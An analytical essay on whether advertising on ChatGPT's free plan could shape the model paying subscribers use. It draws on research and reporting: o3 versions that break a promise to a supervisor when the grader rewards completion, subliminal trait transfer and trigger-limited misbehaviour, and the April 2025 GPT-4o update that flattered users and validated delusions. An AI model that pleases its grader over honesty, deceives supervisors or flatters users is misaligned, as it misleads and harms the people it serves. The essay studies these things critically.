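An invented calculation shows why. A model can score well through a local trick, which works in one environment, or through a general strategy, which works in all of them. In this example, the general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than each local trick, and each training step doubles the odds of whatever works in that environment. After 12 steps in a single environment, the odds of the local trick and the general strategy have both doubled 12 times, so the general strategy is still a thousand times rarer. If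 the provider instead takes one step in each of 12 environments, the odds of each local trick double once, while those of the general strategy double 12 times, a factor of 4,096, making it about twice as common as any local trick. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking.

ChatGPT's free users ask about nearly everything. Praising a mattress brand helps raise a commercial score in very few of their conversations, while leaving people pleased and curious might help in most of them. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, training on a score from such varied conversations would reinforce engagement habits more than favouritism towards particular advertisers. Engagement habits also fit subscribers' conversations just as well as free users'.

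### Models that learn to please the grader

The most general strategy is for a model to work out what the score rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one training run. It is hard to detect because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same way as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

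The researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model also grew over the run, while the model's choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

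The o3 run had no safety training, so the model that OpenAI released may behave differently. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. This is evidence that training against a score doesn't always make a model side with its grader.

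If a provider trained a model like o3 on a score that counted return visits, the model might learn to look for whatever brings people back, on any topic. The responses subscribers got would then depend partly on what the model had learned to expect from the graders of Plus conversations.

### Traits that travel through data

Companies often train one model on text written by another, so a habit could reach subscribers even if their assistant never trained on a commercial score. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. A second model trained on those lists also developed a preference for owls. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

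The effect did not appear in the experiments when the two models came from different base models. If both start from the same weights, training the second model to imitate the first one's output pushes its weights in the direction the first one's have already moved. Training on the same numbers doesn't push the weights in any particular direction if the two models started from different weights.

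Traits can also last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl trait through ten generations of models. A keyword search found the trait in 56% of answers from the first generation, 21% from the tenth, and none of 300 answers from the original model.

This limit offers subscribers little protection within one company, where models often share an origin. If OpenAI built its ad-picking model and its assistant from the same base model, and trained the assistant on text the ad-picking model wrote, the assistant could still pick up what that model had learned, even if OpenAI first deleted every brand name and sales phrase. There is no sign that OpenAI does this. It could avoid the risk by keeping such text out of the assistant's training data instead of trying to clean it.

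### Tying a habit to a plan

A provider that wanted different behaviour on different plans could write the user's plan at the start of every training conversation, so that the model could learn to link each behaviour to a plan. A very small model shows when this works.

Suppose a habit has strength *c* + *d* on the Free plan and strength *c* on Plus. The shared part, *c*, affects everyone, while *d* switches on only with the Free label. Both start at zero. The provider trains only on free users' conversations, which score best at a strength of 1, so training reduces

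(1 − c − d)²

Each step raises *c* and *d* by the same amount, and both are 0.5 when training ends. Subscribers get half of the habit, even though the label was present throughout training. If the shared part learns three times as fast as the labelled part, subscribers get three quarters of the habit.

Now suppose the provider also trains on Plus conversations, which carry their own label and score best at a strength of 0. Training then reduces

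(1 − c − d)² + c²

The best result is *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, where the AI shows the full habit with free users and none of it with subscribers. In this model a label protects subscribers only if the provider also trains on their conversations and scores them separately.

Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, reach a related conclusion in an economic model that they apply to employees, children and AI. In the model, a trained agent does what it learned in the situations that training covered. In all other situations it follows a general bias, which training has also shifted. For an assistant, this means that a provider can't protect subscribers by leaving their conversations out of training, because the assistant would then follow the shifted bias in those conversations.

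Several experiments show that real networks can learn to limit a behaviour to certain prompts or users. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and its broader misbehaviour also appeared only when the trigger was present. The therapy chatbot learned to tell gullible users from others without labels identifying them.

An explicit instruction can have a similar effect. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it after training. Daniel Tan and colleagues, for example, trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model still used capitals but answered in English. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training did less to make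 Spanish a general habit. When training on free conversations, a provider could similarly instruct the model to keep people chatting, then omit that instruction on Plus. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial remedy and cite later work in which unwanted behaviour still spread.

Labels can also fail in more ordinary ways. Training on Plus might cover work emails and programming but hardly any late-night conversations about insomnia, and the shared part of the habit would remain in those conversations. A new feature might call the model without including the user's plan. The model might also learn to rely on a cue that usually accompanies the free-plan label, such as short questions about shopping, and then treat a subscriber who asks one as a free user.

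A model that has learned to please its grader may use the label to predict how its answer will be scored. This could very reliably keep the habit out of answers to Plus subscribers in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it would depend on the model's guess about the scoring.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trains one model on ad revenue from some users and then measures its answers to others. The therapy experiment comes closest, since it uses one model and has separate results for two groups. But it trains the model on approval instead of ad revenue, and its groups differ in gullibility, while free users and subscribers differ mainly in how the company earns money from them.

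Researchers could run the missing experiment on an open model with simulated users. Each user would have a need, a budget and some tendency to come back after a good conversation. As in ChatGPT, a separate system would place ads below the assistant's answers to free users, and the assistant would never see the ads. Free users would decide whether to click the ads, and subscribers, who would see no ads, would decide whether to renew.

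The researchers would then train models in pairs that differed in one respect. One model's score would include the ad revenue from free users, and its twin's would count only whether free users later subscribed, as it might at a company with no ads. They would need at least three such pairs:

- trained on both plans' conversations, without a plan label
- trained on both plans' conversations, with a label
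- trained only on free users' conversations, with a label

Afterwards, both models in a pair would answer the same questions from subscribers, and any systematic difference would be an effect of the ads on subscribers' answers. The researchers could count how often each model recommended an advertiser's inferior product, agreed with a false claim, or ended by inviting the user to continue. They would also ask both models the same questions as if from free users, to compare the size of the effect on the two plans. If ads raised the share of answers ending with an invitation from 20% to 40% on Free and from 20% to 25% on Plus, a quarter of the effect would have reached subscribers.

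The twin without ads would show how much engagement bias subscriptions produce on their own.

Detecting small leaks would take a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, the researchers would need about 6,500 answers from each model. They would also have to repeat the training several times from different random starts, because two runs can differ by chance, and thousands of answers from a single pair can't show whether that happened. And they would have to report results for lonely or easily persuaded subscribers separately, because an average over all subscribers could hide a harm to 2% of them.

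Researchers who use simulated users would have to guess how strongly ad revenue depends on a habit such as flattery. If they program those users to click more after flattery, a model trained on the clicks will probably learn to flatter. OpenAI has records of real clicks, so it could measure the link and run the same comparison on models it intends to release.

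## What the record of deployed assistants shows

In April 2025, almost nine months before announcing ads, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model partly on user ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of user approval changing a model that free and paying users shared.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one candidate. The training rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules, and liked by users.

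For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model handled memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

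Adding a signal can reverse which of two answers training rewards more, even if the old signals stay the same. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.7 to 7.2. The two answers tie at 20%, and at 30% the flattering answer scores higher, 7.6 to 7.1.

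OpenAI's tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that some of them were more concerned about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already ruled it out: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' doubts.

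The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Nolan describes a screenshot in which someone claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

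Neither of OpenAI's accounts lists the plans that received the update, but a post by Altman shows that both free and paying users had it. On Tuesday, he wrote that OpenAI had rolled the update back completely for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today". The post doesn't show that every paid plan had the update, and business customers may have been on a different schedule.

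For a few hours, OpenAI apparently ran different versions of GPT-4o for free and paying users, so it could separate the plans at least briefly. But it had released the flattering version to both, and paying for ChatGPT did not protect users from a habit that training had put into the weights.

### Daily return as a test of new models

OpenAI's accounts describe the A/B results only in general terms, listing ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. It reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tested those on users. The standout was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to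 come back to it daily.

Before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, so some staff had recognized the flattery in advance, which OpenAI's own accounts don't make clear. The team was right, even though HH did well on return visits. As a remedy, OpenAI announced that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits are an obvious way to measure that, but a company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with daily return would have released the same model, unless it ran the test long enough for people to get tired of the flattery.

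The rollback didn't remove all of the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding. Subscribers therefore had a milder form of the flattery until August, when OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default.

Return visits are also a flawed measure of quality, because daily users count as successes even if they are doing badly. Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is not good evidence that ChatGPT harmed them, because loneliness could cause heavy use as easily as heavy use could cause loneliness.

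GPT-5 was safer, according to the experts Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted, but some users disliked it for being colder. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

In early December, Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o so flattering. According to the article, Altman thought that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from its advantage,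 a large increase in daily users.

These reports rest on internal messages and on employees who mostly spoke anonymously, but OpenAI's public statements are fairly consistent with them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company does track whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly" as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A spokesperson told The New York Times much the same. OpenAI's January 2026 promise not to optimize for time spent therefore did not cover return visits, which the company had publicly said it tracked and which, according to its own staff, had favoured HH.

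In the August statement, OpenAI also gave a reason to trust it to pursue the right goal, which is that people will "decide to subscribe for the long haul" if ChatGPT really helps them. That was a decent argument when OpenAI earned money from individual users mainly through subscriptions. It is weaker for free users who see ads, because each return visit can now earn OpenAI money even if they never subscribe.

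OpenAI repeated in February 2026 that it optimizes answers for "what's most helpful to you". Even if that is sincere, it isn't very reassuring. In April 2025 OpenAI also wanted a helpful model and had a written rule against flattery, but it still released a model that broke the rule. It did so because it trusted measures that didn't distinguish helpfulness from flattery more than it trusted staff who saw the difference.

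### Growth before advertising

ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI released HH or when Turley set the 5% goal. Fortune (2025) reports that the December code red memo delayed OpenAI's advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on the core product. OpenAI was therefore putting ads off when it turned back to user signals.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI wanted to grow. A company that depends on investors and competes with Google has plenty of reasons to want more daily users. The memo does show that OpenAI had plans to sell ads by then, and more daily users would make those ads worth more, but none of the reporting connects HH with advertising.

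OpenAI had no ad business when the GPT-4o update produced serious engagement bias, so the update is not an example of advertising on free plans changing the model that paying users share. It is better evidence of the bias to expect without advertising. If an investigator finds flattery in ChatGPT Plus today, some of it would probably be there even if OpenAI sold no ads.

The record does show, more narrowly, that a reward based on ordinary users' reactions can change the answers that subscribers get. The evidence for this was once limited to theory and experiments with small models, but it has now happened with a released model. The company had a written rule against flattery and released the model despite doubts among its own staff.

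### A chatbot openly tuned for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company set out to make the chatbots engaging and published its methods. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two models. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote several possible replies to each message, usually four, and a much smaller reward model picked the one the user would see.

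Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on user behavior in 50 million partial conversations. Each conversation ended in a reply from the chatbot, with a record of whether the user kept talking and whether they pressed the button for a different reply. They trained one model to predict that the conversation would continue, one to predict that the user wouldn't ask for another reply, and one to predict both. New users then got a chatbot with one of the three reward models, or with none, for thirty days.

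| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The gains are relative to the group without a reward model, so a 30.3% rise might mean that 13 users in a hundred return instead of 10. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

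The second row is relevant to OpenAI's promise about time spent. Training on one signal barely lengthened conversations but increased the number of people who came back a month later by a quarter. An auditor who checked only conversation length would have seen almost no change.

This need not be bad for users. People who don't ask for a different reply may be getting better replies, and people who use a chatbot for entertainment may enjoy it more. Irvine and colleagues measured how engagement responded to training but not whether users were better off, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain in engagement benefited users.

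Star ratings were a weak signal. More than 84% of rated messages got the top score of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be chance. In a separate experiment, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether people kept talking lengthened conversations by about 51%. The GPT-4o problem came from training on explicit ratings, so training directly on what users do next might have had a stronger effect.

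Adding data also helped more than enlarging the reward model. Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5. Free users supply a provider with a great deal of this kind of data.

Chai applied the reward model to replies after another model had written them, without changing that model's weights, so it could switch the reward model off for any group of users, as it did for the comparison group. An AI company could do the same for subscribers. But Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain the writing model on new conversations. After that, turning off the reward model would no longer remove the behavior it had encouraged.

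### Whose conversations train the models

If providers trained only on subscribers' conversations, free users could affect the weights far less. At the end of 2025, none of the three large companies did this. Their rules on training data distinguished personal accounts from business accounts, though those rules may have changed since.

| Company | Personal plans, free and paid | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
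| OpenAI | Used for training unless the user opts out (Free, Go, Plus, Pro) | Not used by default (Business, Enterprise, Education) |
| Google | May be used while the user lets Gemini save activity (free, AI Pro, AI Ultra) | Not used without permission (Workspace) |
| Anthropic | Used if the user allows it, with the switch set to "on" when Anthropic introduced the choice (Free, Pro, Max) | Not used by default (Team, Enterprise) |

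If a user had opted out of training but then rated a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the rating allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. Anthropic also stored the full conversation when someone rated a reply.

A Plus subscriber could therefore keep a chat about insomnia out of training, but would still get a model trained on other people's chats about insomnia. Opting out protects the subscriber's privacy but does not stop advertising on free plans from affecting the shared model. It makes any such effect slightly worse, because subscribers who opt out no longer influence the model through their own chats. Business customers, who by Sacra's estimate bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, have almost no influence of this kind.

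These rules cover the text of conversations. To run an A/B test, a company only has to count which users came back, and it can do that without training on their conversations. So even if a rule kept every free conversation out of training, free users would still influence which model gets released.

### Free users outnumber subscribers

Free users would strongly influence shared feedback even without advertising. OpenAI's figures from early 2026 suggest that ChatGPT has about 17 free users for each subscriber. If everyone rated equally often, subscribers would supply less than 6% of the ratings. Subscribers use ChatGPT more, but even if each supplied five times as many ratings as a free user, they would account for only 23%.

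Suppose that free users prefer a flattering answer 60% of the time and subscribers 45% of the time. The combined figure is about 57%, so training moves the model towards flattery even though most subscribers' ratings went against it. Advertising plays no part in this. Finding that ChatGPT Plus suited the tastes of free users would therefore reveal a real problem for subscribers, but it would not show that advertising on the free plan had changed the model they use.

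Advertising could still make this imbalance worse without anyone intending it. OpenAI says that ads help pay for better free and low-cost plans. If ads paid for free users to have twice as many conversations, and those users gave twice as many ratings, the combined preference for flattery in the example would rise from about 57% to 58%. That increase would count as a leak because it wouldn't have happened without ad revenue, but it would be tiny because free users already gave most of the feedback. A provider could correct it by giving the ratings from each plan a fixed weight.

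There is some evidence against the example's assumption that subscribers like flattery less. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that within days the company put GPT-4o back in the model menu for all paying users, VentureBeat reported. So some people who paid for ChatGPT wanted the warmer model. They may have been few, since Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it. Fortune estimates that this was about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but The New York Times had put daily use in the hundreds of millions, so the real number is probably higher.

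OpenAI could easily answer the question, since it can see which plan each rating comes from, but neither of its explanations of the April update breaks the ratings down by plan.

### Audits since ads began

The most useful outside data on advertiser bias come from companies that help brands appear in AI answers. These companies have a commercial interest in finding dramatic changes, so a result from one of them that shows almost no change deserves some attention.

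*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes a study in which the search-marketing firm SE Ranking put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in the United States. The answers rarely featured the company whose ad appeared below them. They mentioned its brand in 4.44% of cases and cited the exact page it was advertising in 0.09%, according to Search Engine Land. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source for 3.63% of ads, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode.

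Bad matching explains some of this distance, since about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the question. But excluding those ads would raise the rate of brand mentions only to about 5%. OpenAI may be influencing answers in other ways, but it isn't routinely writing the advertiser into them.

Search Engine Land concludes that buying an ad doesn't seem to make a brand significantly more likely to appear in the answer. The figures don't quite support that, because they don't include how often answers to similar questions mentioned these brands before they bought ads. A rate of 4.44% would be a large increase from 2% but a fall from 6%. Without that earlier rate, the comparison with Google is also hard to interpret, since Google's advertisers may just be better known.

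The audit is also better suited to detecting influence from ads while ChatGPT is answering than during training. If OpenAI had trained the model to favour its regular advertisers, the model would favour them whether or not their ad appeared, including on Plus. To detect that, an auditor would have to track how the model treats brands from before they started advertising and compare them with similar brands that never did.

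Two other firms did track ChatGPT's answers over time. The more alarming report, Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, examined 206,412 responses about 43 brands and found that citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 at the start of December 2025. The marketing agency calls this a "smoking gun" and argues that OpenAI was preparing for ads.

The evidence is much weaker than that. The data end on 22 January, more than two weeks before the first ads ran. In December, during the code red, OpenAI had put off advertising and was trying hard to improve ChatGPT, and it also released a new model, GPT-5.2. Seer Interactive stresses that 55.8% of brands lost visibility before the announcement, but that is 24 brands out of 43. If each brand had been equally likely to gain or lose, at least 24 would have lost about a quarter of the time. The average fall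 of 4.2 percentage points was statistically significant by the agency's own tests, which suggests that something changed but does not show why.

*How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* (Halliday, 2026) reports on a far larger dataset from AirOps, which tracks around 3,000 brands across several assistants. When people asked ChatGPT about a particular brand, the average number of citations fell from 4.95 in mid-January to 2.96 in early March. The ad test began on 9 February, midway through this fall. By late March the average had recovered to about 4.5, although the ads were still running. If ads had caused the drop, something else would have to explain the recovery.

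The kinds of source cited changed more permanently. Company and product websites rose from 55% of citations in December to about 62% in late March, while educational sites fell from 14% to under 10%. Answers also mentioned brands more often. Advertisers would probably like these changes, but the low point coincided with the release of GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had designed to combine information rather than list links, and Halliday does not claim to know the cause. AirOps found the same pattern among about 800 brands it had tracked throughout, so new clients joining the data don't explain it.

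People can read such numbers very differently. Seer Interactive interpreted a rise in citations as preparation for ads, but a fall two months later could just as easily be attributed to the ads themselves. OpenAI changes its models so often that almost any date in its advertising business will be close to some shift in the answers.

Comparing free and paid plans wouldn't reveal a bias that both share. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) studied how chatbot response quality differs between free and paid models, and WordLift's *The New Outskirts of the Web* reports that a free plan searched less and checked less before answering. Such differences matter to anyone deciding whether to pay, but they can exist without ads.

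Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of OpenAI's newer formats. An audit of Sponsored Agents would mainly need to establish whether OpenAI trains its assistant on conversations people have with a sponsor's agent. An audit of the brand-suitability pilots would mainly need to test whether ChatGPT has become blander on subjects advertisers avoid, such as addiction or bankruptcy, and whether Plus has changed along with Free. Researchers would need answers saved from before the ads began. They can no longer collect those from GPT-4o, the old default model, in ChatGPT because OpenAI scheduled the model's retirement for 13 February 2026, four days after the ad test started.

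## What happened to subscribers in search, video, music and news

ChatGPT has had ads for only ten months, too short a time to see how they affect a model over many rounds of training. Search engines, video sites, music services and newspapers have carried ads for much longer, and most also have paying customers. They are imperfect stand-ins for an AI assistant, but each gives everyone the same product, such as a ranking system or a newspaper article, and courts and economists have looked for signs that ad money changed it.

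### Search engines and the warning of 1998

Before they founded Google, Brin and Page (1998) expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They wrote this in an appendix on advertising to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which presented a prototype built at Stanford.

"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", the 1998 paper that introduced Google, gives two examples of how ads can conflict with good search results. When someone searched the Google prototype for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold phone ads would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. In the second example, a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline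 by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that search, and a better engine would have made the ad unnecessary. ChatGPT's ads create a similar incentive to withhold answers that would hurt advertisers or make their ads unnecessary.

Brin and Page also predicted that the market would probably tolerate small biases because they would be so hard to detect. A search engine could add a small bonus to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from their competitors' scores. By contrast, an engine called OpenText had reportedly sold the top positions in its results, and it ceased to be a viable search engine after an uproar. Brin and Page's evidence was anecdotal, and they couldn't show that the airline's homepage was missing because of the ad.

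### Google's emails of February 2019

Twenty-one years later, Google's search staff were arguing about the same thing. Google sold the public no ad-free version of its search engine, so all users got the same ranking system. According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), the company kept a firewall between its search and ads teams. The US government's antitrust case made public some emails from a time when that firewall was under strain.

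The thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019) began when finance staff asked the search team for three or four million more daily users, on top of a target of 1.85 billion. Shashi Thakur, who worked on search, replied that he had no way to deliver a precise number of users. He added, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

His colleague Nick Fox, who had previously worked on ads, compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity, with quantity being the number of searches. The ads team had done all it could to raise the price, and it felt the search team wasn't doing enough to raise the quantity. Fox still thought the search team's approach was right. He noted that the ads team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but had also filled two and a half phone screens with ads.

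Thakur explained that the search team couldn't maximize the number of searches without giving up on making them efficient. He compared Google to a shopping mall whose owner wants people to come back often but also wants each visit to a store to be efficient. If search improves, people find what they want in fewer searches, and at first they may see fewer ads. An assistant that settles a mattress question in one reply may likewise reduce its owner's ad revenue at first.

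On 5 February the ads executive Jerry Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over weak search revenue. In the email chain *CONFIDENTIAL* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), they asked for one person from search and one from the Chrome browser team to find out urgently why people were searching less than forecast. They also wrote that Google's managers prided themselves on not asking their teams to worry about revenue. The emergency lasted seven weeks, The Star reports, and Google reassigned search and Chrome engineers to work on it.

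Ben Gomes, who ran search, wrote the next day that his team was "getting too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". He was willing to help investigate why searches had fallen, but not to help recover lost revenue. He had written the day before that search "did make incremental revenue last year", so his team's work was already less separate from revenue than that distinction suggests.

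The pressure continued into the spring, when the ads team wanted to reverse a change to Chrome's address bar that had been live for seven months and had reduced the number of searches. Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team objected that everyone agreed a reversal would be worse for users, and he offered other ways to get more searches, including moving search suggestions higher in the address bar. In the thread *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), Dischler replied that the sales team was about to miss its quota for a second quarter. He asked the others to consider the reversal again and to look for "other ranking tweaks" that could go out quickly. In context, he seems to have meant the order of suggestions in Chrome rather than the order of web pages in Google's results. The emails don't show whether Google reversed the change.

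### Google's reply, and what a worse search engine would cost

In April 2024 the writer Ed Zitron used these emails to argue that Google had made search worse to make more money. Google responded, in a statement printed by Search Engine Roundtable, that its ads systems do not affect organic (unpaid) results. It called Zitron's claim about a ranking update in March 2019 "baseless speculation". It also pointed to trial testimony in which Dischler said that the organic team takes no data from the ads team to decide its ranking, and Gomes said that Google could not increase searches directly "unless we do a better job with search". Zitron answered in Where's Your Ed At's *In Response To Google* that the emails show how willing the ads side was to push the search team around.

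Google's statement and the emails could both be right. The statement is about whether ad data enters the ranking formula. The emails are about whether revenue targets affect which projects people work on and which changes they release, which can happen without any ad data in the formula. The emails prove that the ads team pressured the people who ran shared products, some of whom resisted. In Chrome, the pressure affected what the team chose to build. The emails don't prove that anyone made Google's results worse.

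A test Google ran in 2020 helps explain why such pressure is dangerous. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) recounts that Google deliberately made its search results worse for about three months to measure the effect. The test lowered Google's quality score by a full point, about twice as much as removing Wikipedia from the index would. Search revenue fell by only 0.66–0.99%.

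On Google's 2022 search revenue of $162 billion, that would be a loss of $1.1–1.6 billion. A change that raised ad revenue by more than 1% would therefore have made up for the revenue lost from a drop in quality equal to losing two Wikipedias, at least for a few months. The Google executive Pandu Nayak testified that a much larger drop in quality might drive people away faster, and three months is too short for many people to change their habits.

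Google also had about 90% of the US search market, while a ChatGPT subscriber can move to Claude or Gemini in a few minutes. Even Google sometimes improved quality in response to a rival. In 2017 it found that Bing's first result loaded sooner 98% of the time, and it started a successful project to make its own results faster.

Google's rule of keeping ads separate from results applies to a page where each has its own place. Olson (2026) reports in *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out* that Google has announced ads designed to appear inside AI answers, where the rule will be harder to apply.

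### Neeva and Kagi, two engines without advertisers

Former Google employees Sridhar Ramaswamy and Vivek Raghunathan founded Neeva, a search engine without ads, in 2019. Ramaswamy believed that the focus on ad revenue had compromised Google's results. Neeva opened in the United States in June 2021 at $4.95 a month, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*, and later added a free plan, also without ads. Mezha, citing CNBC, reports that Neeva gained more than 600,000 users, most of whom paid nothing. Neeva closed the search engine in 2023.

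Google argued in court that Neeva failed because of its subscription model. But Neeva's founders wrote that getting people to try a new search engine was harder than getting them to pay for one, as quoted in Thurrott's *Neeva Shut Downs its Search Engine*. The judge wrote that the subscription model was "not the full story" and that poor access to browsers and phones had contributed significantly. Neeva's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether people want search without ads. It does show that a company can build an ad-free product but be unable to reach enough potential subscribers.

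Kagi has survived on a smaller scale. Kagi's *Pricing* lists its unlimited plan at $10 a month, and *More than 50,000 reasons we keep building* reports that the company passed 50,000 paying subscribers in June 2025. If they all had that plan, Kagi would take in $6 million a year. According to a document quoted in the antitrust ruling, research for a world-class search engine costs $2–4 billion a year. Kagi would need between 17 and 33 million subscribers at $10 a month to cover that.

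Kagi therefore gets some of its search results from other companies. 404 Media's *Friendship Ended With Google Now Kagi Is My Best Friend* prefers Kagi to Google but notes that it relies heavily on Google's index. Kagi wrote in January 2026 that it licenses results directly from several smaller suppliers but gets the largest engines' results through third parties. Google would license its results only together with its ads and wouldn't allow changes to how the results appear.

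Kagi shows its subscribers no ads and can reorder the results it gets from suppliers, but it can't easily restore a page that an ad-funded supplier ranked too low to include. There is no evidence that ads have caused this to happen. An ad-free assistant built on an ad-funded provider's model would have the same weakness. The problem would be worse if the bias was in the model's weights, because the company offering the assistant couldn't remove it by reordering results.

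A court remedy may change Kagi's position. In December 2025 the judge ordered Google to supply search results to qualified competitors without requiring them to take its ads. Google gave notice of appeal the next month and asked the court to pause some of the remedies (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*).

### Video: what creators make when ads pay them

YouTube Premium removes the ads that YouTube inserts into videos, but subscribers still see the sponsored promotions that creators include. Subscribers also choose from the same videos as everyone else. Most of the people who make those videos earn money from ads, so a change in the ad rules can change which videos are available to Premium subscribers.

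The best evidence comes from a YouTube rule that allowed creators only one ad break in videos shorter than ten minutes but set no such limit for longer ones. Creators earn roughly $3 to $5 per thousand views for each ad, according to anecdotal figures cited in *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021). At that rate, a video with 100,000 views would bring in $300–500 with one ad break and $900–1,500 with three.

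Many creators didn't know about the rule until November 2015, when a new YouTube tool made it obvious. Kerkhof selected German creators who had probably been unaware of it and compared those who then made more long videos with those who didn't. Creators who care most about money might have lengthened their videos and changed their subjects for other reasons, so Kerkhof used how close their earlier videos had been to ten minutes to predict who would switch to longer ones. Creators had chosen those earlier lengths before they knew that ten minutes mattered.

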